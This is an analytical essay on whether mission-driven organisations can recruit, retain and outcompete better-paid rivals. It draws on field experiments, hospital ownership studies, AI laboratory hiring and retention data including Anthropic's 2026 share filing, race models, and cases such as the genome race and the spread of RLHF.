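Recruits from the career districts made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30 per cent more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25 per cent lower. Few of the recruits went on to the careers advertised on the poster. By 2019, five of the original 307 had applied for higher professional training, and three had got in.

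The career posters attracted applicants who were less prosocial on average, as critics of such appeals would expect. But the most talented applicants were as prosocial as the most talented ones elsewhere, and the panels mostly hired from that group. To see how this can happen, suppose that people could earn 5, 8 or 11 in other work, depending on their talent. Suppose also that the satisfaction of helping is worth from 0 to 4 to them, with every value equally common at each level of talent. They apply if the health job's pay plus this satisfaction exceeds what they could earn elsewhere.

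If a job pays 6, everyone who could earn 5 elsewhere applies. People who could earn 8 elsewhere apply if they value helping patients at more than 2, and these applicants value it at 3 on average. Nobody who could earn 11 applies. If the job pays 9, everyone who could earn 5 or 8 applies, including people who care little about patients, so the average applicant is less prosocial. But some people who could earn 11 now apply too, and they also value helping at more than 2, with an average of 3. An employer that hires the most talented applicants therefore gets more talent without losing prosocial motivation, while one that hires at random loses a little motivation.

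In the simplest of the three studies, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) worked with a Mexican federal programme that was recruiting community development agents for poor municipalities. They randomly varied the advertised wage between recruitment sites, at 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher wage attracted more applicants, who scored higher on intelligence tests and had earned more in their previous jobs. Dal Bó and his colleagues found no sign that these applicants cared less about public service.

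Deserranno offers a convincing explanation for much of the disagreement. The Mexican and Zambian jobs were government posts with a well-known employer and one kind of work, so pay gave applicants little reason to doubt the job's purpose. In Uganda the employer was new to the villages, and the job combined health care with selling. Ability may matter too. Education didn't differ between recruits in Uganda's three groups, perhaps because the candidates were so alike. BRAC lost prosocial recruits without gaining talent, while Zambia's panels had talented people to choose from.

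Recruitment may also matter less elsewhere. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of research slides on a disease surveillance programme, reports that pay and community monitoring both had effects, while changes to recruitment had little effect.

AI safety organisations are probably more like Zambia's health ministry than BRAC in this respect. Their candidates differ widely in what they could earn elsewhere, and the most able have the best offers, so someone who turns down a large salary for a somewhat smaller one is still showing commitment. Higher pay would attract some people who care less about safety, but an organisation that hires on ability needn't end up with them. The Ugandan result is more of a warning to new organisations, because applicants may have little besides pay by which to judge their intentions. Both experiments studied village health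 workers, though, and nobody has run one like them on AI researchers.

### Scientists who accept less to publish

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied people closer to AI researchers. Stern asked biologists with doctorates about their recent job offers, including the salary and whether the employer would let them publish their work.

Simply comparing the salaries of scientists who can publish with those of scientists who can't would be misleading. Suppose a brilliant biologist has offers of $100,000 from a secretive firm and $80,000 from an open one, while an average biologist has offers of $70,000 and $56,000. If the brilliant biologist takes the open job and the average one takes the secretive job, the one who can publish earns $10,000 more, even though each was offered a fifth less for the open job.

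Stern compared different offers to the same person to keep ability constant. In this comparison, the open jobs paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. This is a compensating wage differential in the strict sense, because the person could have taken the higher offer.

But Stern's result isn't evidence of altruism, because scientists may want to publish for recognition or to help get their next job, as well as because they think knowledge should be free. Many of the open employers were companies, so the discount isn't tied to non-profits either. A laboratory that wants to hire good researchers for less can offer them interesting problems and permission to publish, whatever its purpose. Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked doctoral students in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want in exchange for giving up publishing. The answers varied widely, and some students asked for very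 little.

### Better care, higher profits, faster discovery

Experiments on individual workers leave out management, capital and competition. Comparisons of whole organisations include all three, but their results depend on how performance is measured. A hospital can be judged by how many patients it saves, how much money it makes or how well it develops new treatments, and an owner who does well on one measure may do poorly on another.

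Medicine has the best evidence on quality. Devereaux and colleagues (2002) pooled 15 observational studies, covering about 38 million patients, that compared private for-profit and non-profit hospitals, mostly in the United States. The risk of death was 2 per cent higher in the for-profit hospitals. If 50 in every thousand patients die at a non-profit, 51 would die at a for-profit. In a second review in 2004, the same group found that payments for care were about 19 per cent higher at for-profit hospitals.

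The pattern in nursing homes is similar but inconsistent. Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies. All the statistically significant comparisons favoured non-profit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The rest had mixed results or found no significant difference. Non-profit homes had about 11 per cent more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had fewer pressure sores.

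Almost all of these studies are observational, and owners choose where to operate and which patients to seek. Eggleston and colleagues (2008) reviewed the research on hospitals and found that the results depended on the data source, the period and the region. Studies of hospitals that change owners deal with part of this problem. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that converted to for-profit status with similar hospitals that didn't. The converted hospitals' finances improved, but their death rates didn't change detectably. For nursing homes, Gupta and colleagues found that purchase by a private equity firm raised short-term deaths among patients by about a tenth. They compared kinds of for-profit owner, so their finding suggests that the strength of the profit motive matters as well as its presence.

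The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that non-profits have an advantage where customers can't judge what they are buying. A family visiting a nursing home on Sundays can't tell how often the staff turn their grandmother over at night. The owner of a for-profit home can cut spending on night staff and keep the savings. A non-profit may not distribute its surplus to owners, so its managers gain less from doing the same. Customers can't easily judge the safety of an AI model either, so Hansmann's argument would apply to AI companies even if their employees were no more altruistic than anyone else's.

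Hospital studies compare legal forms, but many mission-driven organisations, including Anthropic, are for-profit companies. In *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance*, Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019) measured purpose within ordinary American companies, using survey answers from nearly half a million employees at 429 firms. Employees said, for example, whether their work had special meaning and was "not just a job". The researchers compared these answers with the firms' later accounts and share prices.

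In one study, employees' sense of purpose didn't predict financial results on its own. At some high-purpose firms, employees also described a friendly place where people cared about each other. At others, they said management had a clear view of where the firm was going and made its expectations clear. Only the second group did better financially, and the link came from the answers of middle managers and professional staff rather than those of executives or hourly workers.

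This suggests that shared ideals and warm relations are not enough, and that belief in the work helps when people also know what they need to do day to day. But the study can't show that clear purpose caused the profits, because success may make a company's direction look clearer to its staff. Profit is also the wrong measure for a safety organisation, which might succeed by publishing something that every competitor can use for free.

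The contest between safety and capability work is largely about faster discovery, where the evidence comparing mission-driven and profit-driven organisations is thinnest. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared American life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute funds people rather than projects, gives them longer, and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and also more papers that hardly anyone cited. Neither funder seeks a profit, so the terms of the funding probably explain the difference better than any mission does. A company can offer similar terms if its investors allow it.

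A shared mission can even slow discovery. Besley and Ghatak warn that matching workers to a mission can entrench conservatism, and this can happen in the simple model. The employer whose staff believe in its approach has π at 0.8 and θ at 0.2. Suppose somebody discovers a better approach that would raise π to 0.9. The staff joined because of the old approach and don't believe in the new one, so θ would fall to 0. Switching would reduce effort from 0.5 to 0.45 and the employer's expected profit from 0.25 to about 0.20. A research institute in this position does better by keeping the inferior approach until it can hire people who believe in the new one, whereas a company with indifferent staff would switch at once.

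## Mission and pay at the AI laboratories

Students stuffing envelopes and health workers in Ugandan villages are very different from AI researchers. The frontier laboratories do employ AI researchers, but their record is much harder to interpret than an experiment because they offer recruits both a mission and very high pay.

### OpenAI's early recruits

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit, so it had no shares to offer. Wired reported a few months later that co-founder Greg Brockman had tried to recruit ten leading researchers and that nine joined. Wojciech Zaremba, a founding researcher, told the magazine that rivals had offered him two or three times what he thought he was worth.

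If the recruits described their offers accurately, they gave up money to join, but the mission may not have been their only reason. OpenAI had said it would publish its research, and Stern's biologists had accepted lower pay for the chance to publish. The founding team included some of the most admired people in the field. And the pay wasn't low. According to OpenAI's tax filings, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, earned more than $1.9 million in 2016, though he told the New York Times that he had turned down several times as much.

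In December 2015, Sam Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and he emailed Elon Musk to ask whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, Altman wrote that he thought the mission motivated all of them, but that a raise would be a good signal that OpenAI would take care of them.

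In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take money from investors and give employees a financial stake. It capped the profits, so that the first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in and the non-profit would get anything above that. The cap was generous, since an investor who put in $10 million could make $1 billion. OpenAI said it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing power and on attracting and keeping talented people, and that the new structure would let it offer staff equity like a start-up's. It dropped the cap in a restructuring in October 2025.

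Within four years, a laboratory that had used an unusually ambitious mission to recruit the people it wanted decided that it also needed to offer equity to compete for staff. This is consistent with the simple model of a motivated worker, in which an employer gains by paying a bonus even when its workers believe in the mission. It counts against the stronger hope that a mission can replace money when richer companies are bidding for the same few people.

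### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025 Meta offered more for AI researchers than anyone had before. Altman said that it had offered OpenAI staff as much as $100 million and had failed to recruit them. He turned out to be at least partly wrong. *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* (Nusca and Sternlicht, 2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers for a new team under Alexandr Wang, who had joined when Meta bought 49 per cent of his company, Scale AI.

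Altman responded with a message to his staff, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* describes from WIRED's reporting. He wrote that Meta had failed to get its first choices and had gone "quite far down their list", and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He also said OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation, and promised to do this fairly instead of only for the people Meta had approached.

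Gizmodo treats the promise as an admission that the mission was no longer enough. That seems a little harsh, since Altman had already combined mission and pay in 2015, and even a committed researcher may resent a colleague getting a huge raise for threatening to leave. Amodei made a similar point about fairness but made the opposite decision. According to OODA Loop, he refused to match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and he said his employees were staying anyway.

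OpenAI had also used money to keep staff from leaving for a rival with a purer mission. Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, a company that says it will build safe superintelligence and has released no products. Nolan cites a Reuters report that OpenAI tried to stop people from following him by offering retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more. The offers suggest that these researchers cared about pay as well as mission. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in June 2025. Gross was an investor and executive, though, and Sutskever said that the technical team was staying on under Sutskever's leadership.

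It's hard to tell how well the laboratories' missions kept researchers from leaving for higher pay at Meta. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* counts 41 publicly reported moves between the main laboratories up to August 2026, of which 24 were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025. These figures are rough, since another page from the same firm counts only 14 moves over almost the same period. More importantly, they leave out the people who turned offers down. If Meta approached 30 people to recruit those 24, missions kept very few from leaving, but if it approached 300, most turned down very large sums. Meta hasn't said how many people it approached, and the press rarely reports refusals.

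Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some of Meta's highly paid recruits also left quickly, a few of them for OpenAI. This fits Altman's slogan fairly well, but those who went to OpenAI may have gone for its models or colleagues rather than its mission.

### The SignalFire figures

People who think Anthropic's mission gives it an advantage in hiring usually cite SignalFire (2025), which estimated that 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. It also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

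SignalFire is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and uses its data to help them hire. It based the retention figures on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update when they leave a job. It couldn't separate Meta's AI researchers from its other employees, so the 64 per cent figure also covers staff in other jobs, such as advertising sales.

The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind means very little, because Anthropic was tiny when it hired the people in question. If there were 200 of them, two percentage points is four people. Nolan also reports that DeepMind has held some researchers to noncompete agreements of six to twelve months, which would discourage them from leaving regardless of what they thought of its mission. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to dismiss, but both companies recruit on a mission, so for mission to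 explain the gap, their staff would have to differ in how much they believe in it.

The eight-to-one ratio may also partly reflect the companies' different sizes, since SignalFire doesn't explain whether it adjusted for them. The Information once reported headcounts of 770 at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic. At those sizes, about two and a half times as many people would move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction, even if employees of both were equally likely to switch. If eight to one is a simple count of moves, the difference per employee is closer to three to one, which would still be large.

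TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says Anthropic's 80 per cent retention rate covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. The two years over which their retention was measured had ended by early 2025, before Meta began making its offers, so the rate doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff resisted those offers.

SignalFire hasn't really updated the comparison. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), covering SignalFire's next report in August 2025, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too new to assess retention well. The text of the 2026 edition (SignalFire, 2026) gives no new retention rates for individual laboratories. It does report that the laboratories' staffing increasingly resembles that of big technology companies, especially in sales, marketing and design, and that the idea of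 them as a radically different kind of organisation "is fading".

Fortune (2026) published newer figures from the firm Zeki, which look even better for Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

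But this ratio mostly measures growth. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 researchers, and 10 quit at each. Researchers are equally likely to quit at both, but the ratio is higher at the company that grows faster. If the first triples in size, it has to hire 210 people, and its ratio is 21 to 1. If the second grows to 110, it hires 20, and its ratio is 2 to 1.

### Moves in 2026

The start-ups that former OpenAI employees founded with the strongest sense of purpose have had trouble keeping their own staff. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and brought about 20 OpenAI employees with her. Verdict reports that one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta by October. It also reports that Luke Metz and the chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, left in January 2026, with Metz returning to OpenAI. Lilian Weng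 then became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, by Axios' count. She said the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

Thinking Machines had $2 billion in funding and, by early 2026, one product. Despite any mission they shared at the start, people who had given up senior jobs to build their own company left in less than two years and went back to companies with far more computing power and more valuable shares.

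Google lost two of its most famous researchers in the middle of 2026. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer design behind today's language models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic. The moves alone don't show why either man left. A believer in Anthropic's mission could cite Jumper's move as evidence of its appeal, but Shazeer left Google at about the same time for a company with a different reputation.

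A single unnamed source told Axios that Amodei had expressed concern about new recruits who join for the money rather than the mission. The concern would be reasonable. Exame (2026) calculated in August that $100,000 of Anthropic stock from 2023 would be worth about $23 million on paper, before dilution. People who applied in 2026 had probably read about gains like this, which someone who joined in 2022 could hardly have counted on.

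### What Anthropic's filing shows

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and the documents give the best view so far of how a laboratory combines a mission with pay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.

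The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) found the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in Anthropic's prospectus, along with a warning that the company cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Such warnings are routine in a prospectus. The company's structure is more informative than the wording, because it protects the founders from shareholders who might want to abandon the mission but doesn't stop the founders from abandoning it themselves.

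One class of Anthropic's shares goes only to employees and gives them votes on a few special matters but no money. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This resembles the experiments in which groups attracted cooperative people by demanding a sacrifice, since an employee who came only for the money has little reason to give it away for a vote. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their own shares, but Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that these pledges aren't binding and each founder planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the offering.

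The filing also shows that SignalFire's 80 per cent retention figure covers only a small part of Anthropic's present staff. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. More than four in five of the 5,300 had been there for less than two years, so nobody can yet calculate a two-year retention rate for most of the staff. The employees counted in SignalFire's figure joined when the company was much smaller.

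Anthropic doesn't save money by hiring people who believe in its mission, either. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* divides the company's personnel costs in one recent quarter by its headcount and gets about $322,000 per employee, nearly two-thirds of it in stock. That figure includes bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, so it overstates what people took home. Even so, Anthropic pays far more than non-profits that hope their mission will let them pay less.

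Employees' combined stake in Anthropic was worth about $232 billion at the offer price when its shares began trading on 19 November (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average was about $44 million each, but holdings varied greatly. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million and about 5,100 held more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million, but it counted only vested equity, which people keep if they leave, and assumed a lower share price. Both firms used models because the filing doesn't list each employee's holdings.

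### Why people stay

Apart from mission, the most obvious explanation for Anthropic's retention is the rising value of its equity. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that on 30 September employees and other option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested. The remaining $46 billion comes to nearly $9 million per employee, and people normally lose unvested options when they resign. Coxon's resignation shows that some people will give up such money, but it would be surprising if most did.

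Equity is a weaker explanation for the retention gap SignalFire found between Anthropic and OpenAI, because employees of both companies had a strong financial reason to stay. Anthropic's valuation rose about fifteenfold between 2023 and March 2025, from roughly $4 billion to $61.5 billion. OpenAI's rose about tenfold over a similar period, from about $29 billion to $300 billion.

The best way to isolate equity's effect on retention would be to compare people hired just before a jump in the share price with people hired just after it. They would have much the same colleagues, projects and mission, but the first group would have far more to lose by leaving. If both groups quit at the same rate, money isn't what keeps them. Anthropic could quickly make this comparison using its own personnel records.

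A second possibility is that people like working for a company whose products are successful. SignalFire itself mentions how popular Claude had become with developers. Anthropic did less well for a while in the third quarter of 2026, when, according to thezvi, users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's new one was impressive. If resignations rose that summer and fell again once Anthropic had a better model, the success of its products was part of why people stayed.

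Researchers also say they care about access to computing power and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A researcher who stays because she can run large experiments would move to any company that offered larger ones, whatever its mission. Laboratories constantly move computing power between teams, so they could check whether researchers leave sooner after their team's share is cut.

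Colleagues also influence where researchers work. All three researchers in OpenAI's Zurich office left together for Meta in June 2025, only about half a year after moving together from DeepMind to OpenAI. They stayed a team while working for three companies with different missions in less than a year. If people mostly follow their collaborators, a company that happens to gather a good group early will keep it for a long time, and will probably attribute this to its culture.

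The mission's effect on staff would be easier to measure if the mission changed while everything else stayed roughly the same. Something close to this happened at Anthropic in February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic could compare resignation rates over the following months between employees who had stressed safety when they applied and those who hadn't. It would have to rely on their original applications, because people who have decided to leave may remember their motives differently. OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023 isn't conclusive evidence, because the people who threatened to leave with Altman had both a leader and a great deal of equity to protect.

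Anthropic's stock-market listing may soon provide another test of employees' motives. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, and up to another 35 per cent after the company reports its annual results. Another million dollars matters much less to someone who already has a hundred million, so when the richest employees choose between safety and capability work, pay should matter less and their beliefs about the good they can do should matter more. The test is imperfect because status and curiosity could still influence their choices. But altruism was probably a motive all along if many of these 600 or so people leave for small safety organisations or fund new ones, and probably wasn't if they mostly spend the money on themselves.

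Even then, retention alone would not show that a mission makes organisations better. A mission could keep people in their jobs without improving their work, and it could attract excellent people who leave after a year. SignalFire's figures don't measure how much anyone discovered.

### The strain of caring

The Financial Times reported in September 2026 on stress among AI safety staff, a plausible downside of hiring people who believe in the mission. In the simple model, a worker always stops before extra effort does her more harm than good, so the model omits this downside. A safety researcher who thinks human survival may depend on the next few years will struggle to know when to stop, and a manager who shares that belief may not help her decide.

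Capability researchers are under pressure as well. OpenAI closed for a week in the summer of 2025 so its staff could "recharge", although Gizmodo suspects it also wanted to get them away from Meta's recruiters. Weng's health suffered from being a co-founder, which is exhausting at any start-up. Finding out whether the mission itself wears people down would require comparing safety and capability staff who work similar hours at the same company.

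If it does, a two-year retention rate could easily fail to show the problem, because people may burn out in their third or fourth year. Safety organisations would then lose researchers who had just become experienced enough to supervise the many young people trying to enter the field.

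## Whether a small coordinated group can counter a larger rival

Even if a safety organisation's people are generous, work well together and stay for years, the organisation is still small. Whether it can counter a much larger rival depends on its goal, because "counter" can mean three different things.

A small group could try to counter a larger rival by building the technology first. To build a safe superintelligence before anyone builds an unsafe one, the group needs most of what its rivals have, including similar computing power. The strategy also works only if being first decides the outcome, which was Yudkowsky's condition when he argued for a small team.

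Countering a larger rival can mean supplying safety methods that the rival then uses. A small group can do this without outproducing anyone if it has one good idea and the companies have a reason to adopt it, such as a better product, a law or the fear of an accident.

Countering a larger rival can also mean blocking or slowing it. To do that, the group has to control something the rival can't easily replace, such as a scarce component, legal permission or the work of key staff. Employees threaten to withdraw that work when they petition or resign. Five people in the right position can block or slow a company that could work around a thousand others.

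### The arithmetic of a race

Economists often model a race as a lottery in which effort buys tickets. If the small side makes an effort of S and the large side an effort of B, the small side wins with probability

S / (S + B).

A group of 200 people has a 9 per cent chance against 2,000 equally productive people. If good cooperation makes the smaller group's members twice as productive, they count as 400, and the chance rises to about 17 per cent. They would need to be ten times as productive to have even odds.

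Someone who thinks human survival is at stake might consider the rise from 9 to 17 per cent well worth having. But AI research also needs computing power, and cooperation doesn't create any. Suppose a side's output depends equally on both:

output = √(a × L × K),

where L is the number of people, K is computing power and *a* is how productive each person is. A side with a tenth of its rival's people and a tenth of its computing power produces √(a × 0.1 × 0.1), or 0.1 × √a, of what the rival does. To draw level, it needs √a to be 10, so its people must be a hundred times as productive.

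| Productivity of the small side's people, relative to the rival's | Chance of winning if only people matter | Chance if computing power matters equally |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 9% | 9% |
| 1.3 times | 12% | 10% |
| 2 times | 17% | 12% |
| 10 times | 50% | 24% |
| 100 times | 91% | 50% |

Cooperation can't plausibly make a team a hundred times as productive as its rival, because it only recovers effort that people would otherwise waste or hold back. If the rival's staff lose half their time to office politics and duplicated work, a team that loses none is twice as productive. For a hundredfold advantage, the rival would have to be wasting 99 per cent of its staff's time. In the public goods games at St. Gallen, the most generous groups gave about 1.9 times as much as the average random group and 1.3 times as much as the best random ones. Staff at a company with managers and bonuses probably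 cooperate better than a random group of students.

The lottery model could understate the small group's chance of winning, because large organisations duplicate work. If ten times the people produce only about three times as much, the small group's chance is 24 per cent, even if it cooperates no better than its rival. The model could also overstate that chance, because it leaves a lot to luck. If the stronger side wins more reliably, with chances that depend on the square of each side's effort, 9 per cent becomes 1 per cent. The formula for output also assumes that clever people can always make up for a lack of computing power, which is not true when an experiment needs a fixed amount of it.

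### Small groups and small teams

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose ten firms would equally share a $10 million gain from a tariff, and lobbying for it costs $500,000. Each firm gains $1 million, so any one of them would pay the full cost of the lobbying. If a million consumers would lose the same $10 million, each loses $10, and none will spend $500,000 to prevent it. Olson thought large groups usually act together only when they can reward or punish members individually.

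A salary is that kind of reward, so although Olson's theory explains how ten firms can defeat a million unorganised consumers, it gives little reason to think that 200 researchers can outwork 2,000 employees. In politics, it implies that AI companies, which are few and have a great deal at stake, have an advantage over a public that would benefit from safer AI but is hard to organise. Altruists can partly offset this advantage, since someone who counts every consumer's $10 loss as her own will pay for the lobbying. Experiments also suggest that group size matters less than Olson thought. Isaac, Walker and Williams reported in 1994 that groups of 40 and 100 people playing public goods games gave at least as large a share of their tokens as groups of 4 and 10.

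Other researchers have looked at whether small teams make different kinds of discovery. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a preprint of an influential 2019 article in Nature, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cited it and ignored the work it had built on. Their index is

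D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite it together with at least one source, and R is the number that cite only its sources. If 60 later papers cite it alone, 20 cite it with a source and 20 cite only the sources, D is 0.4.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited papers, but 72 per cent more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Some of this reflects differences in who works alone and what they work on, but about two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' work on teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject.

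The evidence is weakest for computing, the field most relevant here. Small teams were more disruptive than large ones in 90 per cent of disciplines, but computing was among the exceptions. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the database covered only journals. Small teams funded by major government funders were also no more disruptive than large ones, which is a concern for anyone funding small safety groups in the hope of disruptive research.

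There is now serious doubt that the effect exists for papers. Large teams cite more sources, and a longer list of sources automatically lowers the index. Suppose each later paper that cites a study has a 5 per cent chance of also citing any one of the study's sources. If the study has 10 sources, 40 per cent of those later papers will cite at least one of them. If it has 40 sources, 87 per cent will, and the study will look much less disruptive even though its ideas are the same.

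Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, defended the original finding. They reported that it holds after adjusting for the number of sources a paper cites, and that small teams' work can take a decade or more to show its importance. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, then randomly deleted sources from large teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Larger teams then scored as more disruptive, whether they followed citations for 2 years or 30. Huang and Xie also built an index that compares a paper with one source at a time. On this index, average disruption rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and the index identified prize-winning research much better than the old one.

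Huang and Xie have the stronger argument about papers, since a measure of breakthroughs should identify famous breakthroughs. But they don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, and they didn't examine patents or software. Even if Wu and colleagues are right, a "small team" in their data means a short list of authors, and a large company can employ a hundred small teams. For example, eight people working at Google wrote the paper that introduced the transformer.

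### The genome race

The race to sequence the human genome looks at first like public-spirited scientists holding off a company. The American government set up the Human Genome Project in 1988 to sequence it in 15 years, and laboratories in several other countries joined. The project's scientists agreed at a meeting in Bermuda to release their data daily.

In May 1998, Craig Venter and his partners announced a company, later named Celera, that would "race" the public Human Genome Project at a far lower cost. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, explains that the company's new sequencing machines could run around the clock. Venter planned to finish in three years, four years ahead of the public project. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, he also planned to build commercial databases and release data every three months. When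 scientists on the public project objected, he replied that a company didn't have to release anything.

The public project had sequenced less than 15 per cent of the genome in 11 years, according to *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*. Faced with a competitor, its leaders asked for more money and decided to produce a rough draft first. Both sides announced drafts on 26 June 2000.

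The mission-driven side was large, though. *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology* puts federal spending on the project at more than $3.8 billion between 1988 and 2003. That total overstates the cost of the race because it includes years of work before and after it, but the public scientists were hardly short of money. Their experience shows that a well-funded mission can keep up with a company, while AI safety needs the much stronger claim that a small group can counter a larger rival.

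Celera, whose people worked for profit, has the strongest claim in this story to having countered a larger rival. It got a tie partly by using the public project's work. *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* describes how Celera combined its own fragments with the project's free data and then charged for access to its database. The public scientists shared their work openly, as one would hope altruists would, and this helped their competitor.

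They could do this because their goal was unusually easy to protect. They wanted the sequence to be available to everyone, and once they had published it, Celera could no longer keep people from reading it. A safety group that publishes a safe AI model doesn't get the same protection, because others can still build a dangerous one.

### Volunteers against GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI sold access to the model but didn't let people download it. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who had met on a chat server, set out to build an equivalent that anyone could download.

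In early 2022 the volunteers released the 20-billion-parameter model described in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022). It has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, supplied the processors. According to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, the volunteers trained the model on twelve servers, and it gained far more from seeing five worked examples of a task than GPT-3 models of similar size did. The volunteers had built a good model for its size, but they lacked the computing power to build one as large as GPT-3.

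BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, trained a model with 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. It could do so because the French state granted the researchers time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, according to the acknowledgements in *BLOOM* (2022). BigScience released the model in July 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a month before OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

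Neither group was short of people. The GPT-3 paper lists 31 authors, far fewer than BigScience had members. In terms of the formula, the volunteers had plenty of L but very little K, and they advanced when somebody gave them more K. They also had the easier task, because OpenAI had already shown that this kind of model worked and had published the general method.

The volunteers did influence the larger companies through the work they gave away. EleutherAI released the Pile, the large collection of text on which it trained its model, and Meta used part of it to train the first of its LLaMA models. This was a mixed success for a group that hoped to help outsiders study AI safely, because the release also helped a frontier laboratory.

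### How one safety method spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of a small group's safety work reaching almost everyone. In 2017, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip, which took less than an hour.

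OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language, first to adjust a model's style and later to improve its summaries. In early 2022 they reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Other developers copied the approach on a much larger scale. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons and that Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs.

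The contest model doesn't apply here, because the larger side helped the method succeed. Six people had the idea, and companies with thousands of employees paid to develop it and brought it to hundreds of millions of users because it made their products better. A company would adopt such a method even if nobody there cared about safety. A method that makes a model slower or less useful would need a law or public pressure behind it.

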